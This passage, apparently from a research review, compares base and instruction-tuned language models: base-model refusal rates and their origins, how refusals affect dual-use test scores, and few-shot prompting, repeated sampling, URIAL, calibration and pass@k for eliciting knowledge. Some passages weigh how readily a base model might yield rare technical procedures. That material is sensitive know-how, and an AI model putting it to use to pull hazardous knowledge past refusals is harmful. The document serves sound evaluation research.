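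More recent base models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones quite well. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and only 5.5% of the safe ones, which suggests that the refusals were not just random failures to answer.

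An automated classifier labelled 62% of the replies that were not refusals as harmful, but it could apply this label to a reply that only repeated the request or began to comply. By this loose standard, about 27% of the replies to all the unsafe requests were harmful, and about 16% were neither refusals nor harmful. A base model that refuses half of all requests therefore may not give useful answers to the other half.

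### Where the refusals come from

One explanation for base models' refusals is that pretraining data now includes chatbot output. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's.

Critics of the 2024 experiment suggested that the developers' choice of data might explain the refusals. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. If a filter removes many replies that comply with harmful requests, refusals will make up a larger share of the remaining replies. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes synthetic text and instruction data in pretraining, and the critics suspected that Qwen 1.5 had been pretrained on similar data.

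A third view is that ordinary human text is enough to explain why base models refuse. People often turn down requests, and a reader who sees a harmful request to an "assistant" would expect the assistant to say no, but might expect a different reply from a villain's henchman.

LLaMA 1 is the best evidence that base models can refuse requests without having trained on ChatGPT's transcripts. It refused about half the requests, although its training data came from before ChatGPT. In a follow-up test, Pythia-12B, whose training text is a public collection from 2020 called the Pile, refused 13%. The description of the speaker had a large effect. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused every request, though often incompetently. ChatGPT's transcripts may still explain why newer base models refuse more fluently, but they can't explain the gap between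 LLaMA 1 and Pythia, which may partly reflect Pythia's tendency to write nonsense.

Olmo 3's training data is public, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues found documents in both the pretraining and midtraining data with paragraphs that began "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". "As an AI" suggests a chatbot, but people also write the other two phrases. To find out which of these documents affect the model's refusals, researchers would have to remove some of them and train the model again. Wang, Dravid and colleagues ran this kind of experiment for mathematical reasoning, but the published refusal results only compare the model's behaviour and internal activity with existing text.

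Some developers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of synthetic dialogues in which one speaker declines a harmful request. The dialogues often use personal names or occupations such as "student" and "teacher" in place of the labels "User" and "Assistant". A model trained on them can refuse harmful requests before any post-training.

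A later experiment suggests how a base model could combine ordinary refusals with moral views. A researcher fine-tuned a Mistral base model on 6,000 examples. Nearly half were everyday questions and answers, nearly half were answers from a Catholic point of view, and a tenth were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, such as an unclear question. None showed a refusal on moral grounds. The model then refused about 80% of some 40 requests that Catholic teaching would oppose and 8% of 40 unrelated requests. When the training data left out the non-moral refusals, the model refused about 17% of the requests that Catholic teaching would oppose.

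The model might have read about Catholics refusing such things, so the researcher repeated the experiment with an invented religion devoted to grass. That model refused about 60% of the requests that broke the religion's rules. The question sets were small, and an AI judge counted the refusals. Still, the results fit the human-text explanation, in which a model that has learned to say "I can't help with that" for mundane reasons can extend it to requests its speaker would find wrong.

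Post-training may do more than strengthen this habit. The 2024 researchers concluded that it mostly amplified an existing refusal mechanism in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, though not in LLaMA 1. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests as a base model and 98% after full post-training. They also found little similarity between the two versions in the internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, so post-training seems to have built a largely new refusal signal, at least in that model.

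### How refusals distort scores

Many tests of written answers score a refusal as a wrong answer. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) scored refusals as zero in its long-form virology test of four tuned models. This scoring is reasonable for estimating what a released product gives its users, but it can hide a lot of knowledge. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's released models scored about 0% on a long-form biology test because they always refused, while the expert baseline was about 20%.

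If refusals score zero, a base model that refuses half the questions would lose half the possible marks, and a tuned version that refused less would appear to know more. Leaving out the refused questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the remaining questions may be easier. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both versions answered, report refusals separately, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

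## Prompting base models for ordinary facts

Questions about ordinary facts avoid the two main difficulties with written answers, which are refusals and grading. The area of a lake is harmless information, so a model should not refuse to give it, and anyone can check the answer in an atlas. Researchers can therefore measure fairly precisely how many facts a base model can produce with a good prompt, and how many of those the instruction-tuned version can still produce.

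### Why solved examples and unfinished sentences work

Suppose someone gives a base model the words "The area of Vygozero is". Vygozero is a lake in north-western Russia. The next word could be a number, but it could also be "popular" (with anglers) or "sparsely" (populated), because the sentence might come from a table of lakes, a travel guide or a regional history.

Solved examples in a prompt rule out most continuations that don't answer the question. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) includes a prompt that gives the areas of Lake Victoria and the Bodensee (Lake Constance) in square kilometres, in two sentences of the same form, and then breaks off in a third sentence about Vygozero. A text that opens this way will almost certainly continue with a number in the same unit.

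Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put this idea into mathematics. In their account, the model implicitly infers which kind of document it is continuing, and its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | kind, prompt) × p(kind | prompt)

The sum runs over all kinds of document (Xie and colleagues write it as an integral). Solved examples affect the sum mainly through the last factor. As an invented example, suppose the model starts with a 2% probability that it is continuing a list of lake areas, and each solved example is ten times more likely in such a list than in any other text. Each example then multiplies the odds of a list by ten, so the probability rises to 17% after one example, 67% after two and 95% after three.

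Xie and colleagues proved that a model identifies the right kind of document as examples accumulate, as long as that kind differs enough from the others to outweigh the oddness of the prompt. Such prompts are odd because real documents rarely jump from one person's nationality straight to another person's name. The proof covers a simplified artificial language, so it shows how examples could work in a real model but doesn't establish that they do.

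An experiment on Llama-2-7B fits the account well. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on the physicist Peter Grünberg, who was born in 1939 and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. The prompt "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg" did not make clear which year the list was about, and the model continued with 2007. When four names and birth years came before Grünberg's name, it continued with 1939.

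When the four examples contained false birth years, the model's answer went back to 2007. False years did no harm when each example was a sentence containing "was born in", because that wording made the question clear. Bare pairs need to be correct because they have to convey the question as well as the format. Wu, Khan and colleagues used 50 bare pairs in their main tests.

None of these prompts contains the area of Vygozero. If the model's weights don't encode it either, the model will still write a plausible number to fit the pattern. A prompt that reliably produces answers therefore also produces confident guesses.

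### Sampling the same answer 64 times

In a research competition to fill in a database from a model's memory, Khalil and Mourad dealt with guesses by asking each question many times and keeping the answers that recurred. The rules allowed models of up to 32 billion parameters and banned web searches, outside sources and fine-tuning. The questions covered six kinds of fact, and nearly a fifth of the questions, such as where a living person had died, had no correct answer.

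For an area, their system worked as follows:

1. It put five solved examples in the prompt, ranging from small areas to very large ones so that the model would not lean towards one size, and ended with the unfinished sentence.
2. The model completed the sentence 64 times, with enough randomness for the completions to differ.
3. The software found the largest group of numbers within 5% of a common value (the competition's margin of error) and returned the median of that group.

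For example, if eight completions gave 1,250, 1,240, 1,270, 1,250, 980, 1,400, 2,400 and 125, the first four would form the largest group and the answer would be 1,250.

For most other facts, the system took up to 256 completions and kept every answer that appeared in a large enough share of them. A city of death had to appear in at least 40% of 128 completions. If no answer appeared often enough, the system left the fact blank. It also left the city blank if all 16 completions in a separate check on whether the person was dead gave the person as alive.

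The competition scored each question by 2T / (S + G), where S is the number of answers given, G is the number of correct answers that exist, and T is the number of given answers that are correct. A blank scored 1 if the question had no correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table compares the base version of Google's gemma-3-27b with the best system Khalil and Mourad could build around the tuned version's chat interface.

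| Kind of fact | Tuned model, chat | Base model, completion |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 |
| Seating capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 |
| Stock exchange listings | 0.784 | 0.872 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 |
| Land borders | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| All questions | 0.568 | 0.684 |

The tuned model's prompts included six solved examples and varied hints on how to approach the question, and the model then judged each candidate answer separately. Even with this help, it did worse than the base model on every kind of fact. The gap was largest on areas and seating capacities, where the answer is an exact number, and smallest on land borders, where both versions got nearly every answer right.

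### How much tuning cost four models

Before choosing a model, Khalil and Mourad ran a trial with 100 area questions. They tried several wordings, drew 8 to 12 samples for each, and counted a question as correct if the most frequent answer was right. The base version of gemma-3-27b scored 0.88. The tuned version scored 0.59 in chat and 0.58 with completion prompts, so the chat format does not explain its lower score.

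They repeated the trial with three other models. They also ran the whole competition system on the base and tuned weights of all four models, changing nothing else. The "ceiling" in the table is the share of questions for which at least one sample contained the right answer.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Ceiling, base to tuned | Loss on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
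| gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 to 0.47 | 0.085 |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 to 0.69 | 0.085 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 to 0.77 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 to 0.87 | 0.016 |

The trial scores are slightly too high, because each one is for the wording that did best on those same 100 questions. The last column is the fairest measure of how much tuning lowered scores. For gemma-3-27b, that drop accounts for roughly three quarters of the 0.116 gap between the two systems. The rest came from the different ways of prompting and choosing answers.

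Tuning did not reduce gemma-2-27b's performance on the whole task, and it reduced Mistral-Nemo's very little. Since gemma-2-27b has the same developer and nominal size as gemma-3-27b, instruction tuning evidently need not cause the loss. Khalil and Mourad think the loss depends on the particular tuning run, but four pairs of models are too few to show which aspect of the run matters.

Other comparisons differ on how common such losses are. Wu, Khan and colleagues tested 35 base and 14 tuned models on 20,000 facts from Wikidata, and the tuned models did worse than their base versions in almost all cases. Most of the facts the tuned models got right were ones their base versions also got right. However, the test used long lists of bare pairs, a format much closer to pretraining text than to a chat. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested population statistics and found that the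 tuned version did as well as the base version or better in every pair, including Gemma 3 27B, though all the models did poorly. Tuning can evidently make a model worse on areas without making it worse on every kind of fact.

### Forgetting or rarer output

Gemma-3-27b's ceiling fell from 0.95 to 0.69 after tuning, so the tuned model never produced the right area for 31 of the 100 questions, compared with 5 for the base model. Khalil and Mourad first write that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned", but later that these facts became extremely rare in its output. Their data support only the second, weaker claim.

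The reason is the small number of samples. If a model gives the right answer with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An answer with a probability of 5% would appear at least once in ten samples only 40% of the time, but in 64 samples 96% of the time. At 1%, the figures would be 10% and 47%, and reaching 92% would take 256 samples. A model could therefore miss many answers in the trial without having lost them. The full runs drew 64 samples per area question, but the paper gives only their scores, not ceilings.

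Tuning can also make a model's output less varied. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested whether models' probabilities match the numbers given in a prompt, and found that instruction tuning narrows the range of outputs too much. If a tuned model similarly puts nearly all its probability on one figure for a lake's area, ten samples will mostly repeat it, and the ceiling falls even if the weights still hold the alternatives.

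Narrowing alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. If tuning had only made the most common answer more dominant, that answer would usually have stayed the same, and so would the majority-vote score. That score fell from 0.88 to 0.59, so tuning must have changed the most common answer on many questions. It may have damaged the stored facts or changed how the model uses them. Briefly retraining the tuned model on some lakes and then testing it on others could show which. If the model recovered the missing areas, tuning had not erased them.

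The cause makes little difference to someone who can download both versions, because the base model gives the facts more readily either way. It matters more when a developer publishes only the tuned weights. Users could then recover the facts by drawing more samples or retraining the model if tuning had only made them rarer in its output, but not if tuning had erased them.

### Getting longer answers from a base model

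An area fits on one line, but many questions need a longer answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a single prompt, called URIAL, could get a base model to write these too. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with answers in a chatbot's style, usually with a friendly opening, numbered points and a short summary. It is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same whatever the user asks next.

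GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its chat version. Base Mistral-7B scored higher with URIAL (4.63) than its tuned version did (4.44). URIAL also raised base Llama-2-7B's score for factual accuracy from 3.14 to 4.16 without changing its weights, although AI graders can score an answer as more accurate because it sounds confident.

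Lin and colleagues also took a tuned model's answers and checked, at each position, which token the base model would have chosen after the same words. The base model chose the same token 77.7% of the time, and the tuned model's token was among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. The largest differences were mostly in words of style and caution, such as "However" and "sorry". Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers came mainly from pretraining.

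Token-level agreement between a base model and its tuned version is weaker evidence about facts than it looks. In a sentence that gives the area of a lake, only a few tokens state the number, so two models could agree on nearly every token and still disagree about the area. The base model also had the tuned model's words to continue from, which it would not have when generating text on its own.

Later tests showed the limits of prompting more clearly. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared nine base models prompted with URIAL with their official tuned versions on MT-Bench, a set of two-question conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The tuned version scored higher on the opening question in seven of the nine pairs. The GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 on opening questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while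 the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

Scores rose with more examples but levelled off after 10 to 30. Answers to follow-up questions improved when the examples included a second question, but Llama-3.1-8B still fell well short of its tuned version. Part of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

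Examples in the prompt do not always help either. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), examples raised a small Llama base model's score on school mathematics from 57 to 74 but lowered its score on clinical calculations from 62 to 46.

When Zhao and colleagues put only URIAL's three answers in the prompt, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored almost as high as with the full examples (6.94 against 6.99). It did worse with only the questions than with no examples. The examples seem to help more by showing what a good answer looks like than by showing how answers relate to questions.

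Training on answers alone produces a similar result. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good answers with the questions removed. An AI judge preferred its replies to those of a normally tuned version 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of the time. Results were similar for an OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also used this kind of training to test how well a model can handle instructions after pretraining alone.

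Hewitt and colleagues explained this by showing that base models can already match answers to questions. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability than another question's answer 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the tuned version. But it gave all such answers a lower probability than other kinds of text. Even three handwritten rules, which made the model stop sooner, repeat itself less and change how often it used 15 words, raised its win rate to 24%.

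These experiments measure whether a model behaves like an assistant, not how much it knows. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, come closer to testing knowledge. They tuned models on about 123,000 examples after garbling every instruction, for instance by shuffling or deleting words. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.3% both before and after tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 65.8% to 66.0%. Tuning on clean instructions made no difference either. Instruction tuning seems to have barely changed what these two models could recognize.

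### When a repeated answer is a correct one

Repeated sampling gives surprisingly good evidence of whether a base model's answer is right, because the share of samples that agree tends to match the chance that their answer is correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using trivia, harder factual questions and mathematics. They gave each model five examples and drew 50 answers to each question, grouping answers that meant the same thing. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated. For example, among questions where about 70% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, though they got fewer answers right.

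Pretraining may explain why a base model's confidence tends to match its accuracy. If a model assigned 70% probability to its top answers but they were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering that probability slightly. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training finds easy improvements like this one, provided the model can predict, before answering, how likely it is to give each answer.

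Later training can damage this calibration. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the instruction-tuned model remained fairly well calibrated, but the version with further preference training was badly overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also broke calibration in mathematics, even for base models, probably because a model can't predict its answer before working it out. Voting over sampled answers can therefore work better with a base model than with a chat model, even when both know the same facts.

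Voting still fails on errors that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 16 attempts. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but about as many of these consistent ones. Checking for disagreement between samples detected them no better than chance.

Tan and colleagues tested only tuned models and used less randomness than Nakkiran and colleagues, which makes identical answers more common. Consistent errors may be rarer in base models, but they do occur. Khalil and Mourad's base model sometimes kept naming a city of death for a living person, so they added the separate check.

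### The effort involved

By most measures, getting ordinary facts out of a base model takes little effort. The prompts in the competition contained between 4 and 12 solved examples. The full run with gemma-3-27b covered 950 questions in 21 minutes on two H100s (high-end data-centre processors), which is less than three seconds of processor time per question, including all the repeated samples.

Choosing the right model and prompt mattered more than sampling hundreds of times, and fewer samples would have given most of the benefit. The base model scored 0.622 overall with 8 samples per question and 0.629 with 24, both well above the tuned system's 0.568. It scored 0.660 with 64, partly because of a better prompt for stock exchange listings.

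These figures leave out much of the human work. Khalil and Mourad wrote a separate sentence pattern for each kind of fact, designed the check for living people by hand, and used 477 questions with known answers to set the thresholds for keeping answers. They had to reset the thresholds whenever they changed the number of samples or examples. Program length would measure effort more exactly, but it would not include the time and expertise that went into finding the method.

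### Working without an answer key

Some of this should carry over to rare technical knowledge. Solved examples make the question clear in any field, and repeated samples take about as much compute for an obscure branch of engineering as for lakes. A few correct examples of the right kind are often easy to find in published sources, and the model doesn't have to be familiar with them. When Wu, Khan and colleagues replaced 40 of 200 examples with invented people, the model's other answers barely changed, but they became much less certain when 40 of the birth years were false. A newcomer to a field might not notice such mistakes in their own examples.

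Choosing between answers is harder without an answer key. In the trial of area questions, the base version of Mistral-Nemo produced the right answer in at least one sample for 90 of 100 questions, but the right answer was the most frequent one for only 71. For the other 19, a user would have seen the correct area but had no good reason to choose it. The score of 71 also comes from the best of several prompt wordings, which a user could identify only by already knowing some of the answers.

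Voting is also least useful for facts that a model has rarely seen. Even the best system scored only 0.316 on seating capacities and 0.338 on award winners, though both are public information. A real winner and an invented one might each appear in just three of 64 samples. Khalil and Mourad had the model judge such names itself, and its answers helped separate real winners from false ones, but they again needed known cases to decide how far to trust it. Rare technical facts are probably more like seating capacities and award winners than like well-known facts such as which countries border France.

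Agreement is harder to judge for whole procedures than for numbers. Two numbers agree if they are within 5% of each other, but two sets of instructions can differ in every sentence and both be right, or differ only in one quantity that ruins the result. Taking the most common version of each step could also combine parts of two methods that don't work together. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement tracks accuracy in base models for short answers, but nobody has shown that this holds for instructions several pages long.

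A second model can catch some errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only about 10% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But when the two models disagree, a user still has to work out which is right. A user can check a fact about a lake in an atlas in a minute, but checking an unfamiliar technical procedure may take an expert or a successful experiment.

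## Whether instruction tuning adds ability

Khalil and Mourad's results on lake areas show that tuning can make facts harder to get out of a model. But to answer technical questions, a model often has to calculate, reason through several steps or look things up as well as recall facts. Tuned models often do much better than base models on such tasks. Researchers disagree about whether tuned models have learned something new or only do more reliably what base models could already do occasionally.

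### What counts as added ability

Tuning adds ability if the tuned model can do something that the base model can't do under any reasonable prompting or sampling. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by defining a model's "capability boundary" as the set of problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if the trained model solves a problem outside the original model's boundary, and improves efficiency if both models can solve a problem but the trained one does so more often.

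Taken literally, this definition would count almost nothing as new, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to nearly any text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) noted in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Researchers therefore have to limit the number of attempts, and their choice of limit can determine whether an ability counts as new.

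The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Researchers often draw a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With k = 1, the formula gives ordinary accuracy, which can't distinguish new ability from greater consistency. If tuning raises accuracy from 30% to 60%, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. If the base model also reaches 60% with 16 attempts per problem, the second explanation is more likely.

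A large k can make a weak model look strong. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another has a 90% chance on four fifths of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 5% and the second 72%. With 64 attempts, the first scores 96% and the second 80%.

Some of the successes may also be lucky guesses. A model that picked whole numbers below 1,000 at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts, and 20 random guesses at a four-option question would almost always include the correct answer. Finally, pass@k does not test whether anyone could identify the right answer among the attempts without an answer key.

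### Mathematics and clinical calculation

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues tested 16 models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, as pairs of base and tuned versions. They gave each model 20 attempts per problem. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, tuning raised SmolLM-3B's score from 72.0% to 86.2% and a 3-billion-parameter Llama's from 29.0% to 67.2%. The score of the largest model, Kimi-K2, only rose from 93.8% to 94.2%.

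The pattern differed on MedCalc, a test of more than 1,000 clinical calculations such as dosages and risk scores. The table shows pass@20 scores as percentages.

| Model | Tuned, no examples | Base, no examples | Base, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.4 | 42.7 | 52.1 |
| SmolLM-3B | 39.3 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 28.9 | 62.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 52.1 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.2 | 70.1 | 79.1 |
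| Llama3-70B | 44.9 | 51.7 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8 | 63.0 | 79.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 70.1 | 76.2 | 89.4 |

Without examples, the base model did better in six of the eight pairs, but at least one of those results is probably wrong. Munjal and colleagues also give separate scores for seven kinds of calculation, and the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B match to two decimal places on six of them. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so one row may contain the other model's results. The Llama row is also hard to believe because it puts a 3-billion-parameter model ten points ahead of the 70-billion-parameter one. Worked examples raised the other six base models' scores by 9 to 20 points but seem to have lowered these two by about 16 and 17. Since the small Llama's score without examples may be wrong, its fall from 62 to 46 is poor evidence that examples can lower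 scores.

Without those two pairs, the base model leads in four of six, by 6 to 12 points. Part of that lead may come from the sampling method. For base models, Munjal and colleagues started one answer with each of the most likely first tokens, then always took the most likely next token. For tuned models, they drew random samples. The first method guarantees that answers open differently, while random samples from a tuned model may repeat each other, and more varied answers tend to raise pass@20. The Kimi-K2 base model's six-point lead is too large to be chance on a test of this size, but it could disappear if both versions were sampled the same way.

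Poor elicitation can also hide what a tuned model can do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tuned Llama3-70B solved about 58% without examples, compared with 91% for the base model. With eight worked examples, the tuned model reached 91.5%, so tuning had evidently not removed its ability to solve the problems.

The small Llama's 38-point rise on Math-500 is the best candidate for added ability in these results. Some of the rise may come from formatting, because the grading software is designed for answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. For Qwen3-14B, switching to another grader shrank the gap between the base and instruction-tuned versions from 10.8 points to 0.8. An effect of that size couldn't account for all 38 points, but 20 attempts is a fairly small number, and the base model might solve more problems if given more.

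### Base models with examples, and partly tuned models

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, did their own instruction tuning, so they knew exactly which tasks the tuned models had been trained on. They produced 90 tuned models from Llama-2 and Mistral base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, using selections from 37 language tasks. They then compared the tuned models, given no examples in the prompt, with base models that were given examples.

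The two sets of scores had a significant rank correlation, meaning that both kinds of model tended to do well on the same tasks. Tuning helped most on tasks in the training data. The scores were closest on tasks unlike anything in that data. Among those tasks, the base models, when given examples, could also solve every one on which the tuned models beat chance.

The correlation alone is weak evidence that tuning adds nothing, because some tasks are harder than others for any model. In a more informative second experiment, Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained a model to write its own worked examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. The base model's scores again correlated with those of the tuned models, which suggests that tuning had mainly taught the model to interpret instructions. The result may not extend to current post-training, because these were small models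 from 2023 and their training involved no long reasoning.

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, took finished tuned models and partly undid the tuning. Their method, partial adaptation, blends the two sets of weights:

W(λ) = W_base + λ (W_tuned − W_base)

The blended model is the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. The tests varied λ in steps of one eighth for 18 pairs of base and tuned models, using 21 tasks with examples in the prompt, such as classifying texts and extracting short answers. The base model scored higher in nine pairs and the tuned model in the other nine. The best score always came at a λ below 1, and in 17 pairs a blend beat both models.

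The blends' success suggests that tuning adds something useful for these tasks beyond a format that examples can also convey, because learning the format alone should not make a blend better than the base model. It also suggests that full-strength tuning removes something useful. Both effects are small. No blend beat the better of the two original versions by more than 2.5 points, and choosing the best of nine settings on the same test slightly exaggerates the gain. Averaging two sets of weights may also cancel some errors in each.

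The blends that did best on the 21 tasks were worse than the fully tuned models at answering open-ended requests. When an AI judge compared each model's replies with GPT-4's, the blends won between 1 and 17 percentage points less often. The best strength of tuning for conversation is therefore often too high for short, exact answers.

### Post-training in biology

Biology is closer to hazardous technical subjects than school mathematics is. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 small language models on three medical and biological tasks: tracing how a genetic variant leads to a disease, choosing a drug target, and predicting what a protein does. Each received input from a separate model that had learned to read DNA, gene activity or proteins. Fesser and colleagues tested the models on familiar kinds of cases and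 on unfamiliar ones, such as new diseases or species.

They examined three stages of training separately:

- **Continued pretraining** used ordinary next-token prediction on general biology texts. With the smaller of two Qwen3 models on the DNA task, it raised accuracy on unfamiliar cases by about 20 points when supervised tuning followed, and by about 8 points when reinforcement learning came after that.
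- **Supervised tuning** used worked answers to the task itself. The same model's accuracy on familiar cases rose from about 68% after one pass through the data to about 90% after 16. On unfamiliar cases it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes, then fell back to 68% by 32.
- **Reinforcement learning** began from a well-tuned model and improved both kinds of cases. On the DNA task, accuracy on unfamiliar cases rose by about 5 points.

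Supervised tuning can thus make a model look more capable on a test that resembles its training data while making it worse at other things. On the gene-activity task, accuracy on unfamiliar cases fell roughly 18 points from its peak. When Fesser and colleagues split eight passes between the last two stages, supervised tuning and then reinforcement learning, models generally did best on unfamiliar cases with one to three passes of supervised tuning. Reinforcement learning alone did worse, so the models seem to have needed some demonstrations first.

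The large gain from continued pretraining suggests that biology text supplied something the later stages could not easily replace. But the experiment did not measure how often the starting models succeeded over many attempts, so it can't show whether the later stages added ability or drew out ability the models already had. The Qwen3 models also came with a reasoning mode, so they had probably already gone through post-training. Some of the improvement must come from learning to use input from the attached biology models. This is a new ability, since no text prompt could teach it to a base model, but it has little bearing on technical questions in plain text. The scores covered only final answers, so some correct answers may have come from shortcuts.

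### What base models can solve before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could plausibly give a model new abilities, because the model practises on its own attempts and might discover methods that nobody showed it. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained to get mathematics answers right. On a single attempt, the trained models were well ahead, in one case by nearly 30 points on a hard contest. As the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points on one benchmark.

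In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes the model repeat solution methods that already work and stop using others that are occasionally needed.

To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved. The base model had a success rate below 5% on 25 of the problems it solved, and it reasoned validly at least once on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of its 25. On the contest problems, the base model produced valid reasoning in five of its six clear cases and the trained model in four of its six. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the base models' successes.

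Yue and colleagues did find that one form of post-training, distillation, gave a model abilities beyond those of its base version. In distillation, a model trains on long worked solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base version at every number of attempts tested. Distillation is instruction tuning with much longer answers, so this result counts against the simplest form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The content of the answers seems to matter more than whether developers call the training "instruction tuning".

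Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, looked for a way to get a single good answer from a base model instead of many attempts, with no training and no answer key. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software keeps either the old or the new version, favouring the one to which the model gives the higher overall probability.
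4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block.

Karan and Du's method aims to draw whole answers in proportion to p(answer)ᵅ, with α = 4, so that likely answers become much more likely. The more common practice of lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model gives 44% to one answer that begins with "First", and 28% each to two answers that begin with "Let". With α = 2, lowering the temperature reduces the chance of the "First" answer to 38%, because "Let" is the more likely opening. Karan and Du's method raises it to 55%, because that answer is the most likely as a whole.

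On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with the new method and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On difficult science questions, the scores were 27.8%, 38.9% and 39.9%. On programming, the new method scored higher than reinforcement learning, 57.3% to 53.7%, but the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. The new method used about nine times as many tokens. Lowering the temperature alone raised the mathematics score to 69.0%, so most of the gain there did not require the new method. A follow-up, also called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), improves the method by starting rewrites where the model is most uncertain about the next token.

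Karan and Du's largest gains came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, so they are not evidence about base models. Their other two models were from the Qwen2.5 family, as were most of the models in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests. Qwen2.5 base models answer bare questions unusually readily, so other base models may be harder to elicit abilities from.

### What longer training adds

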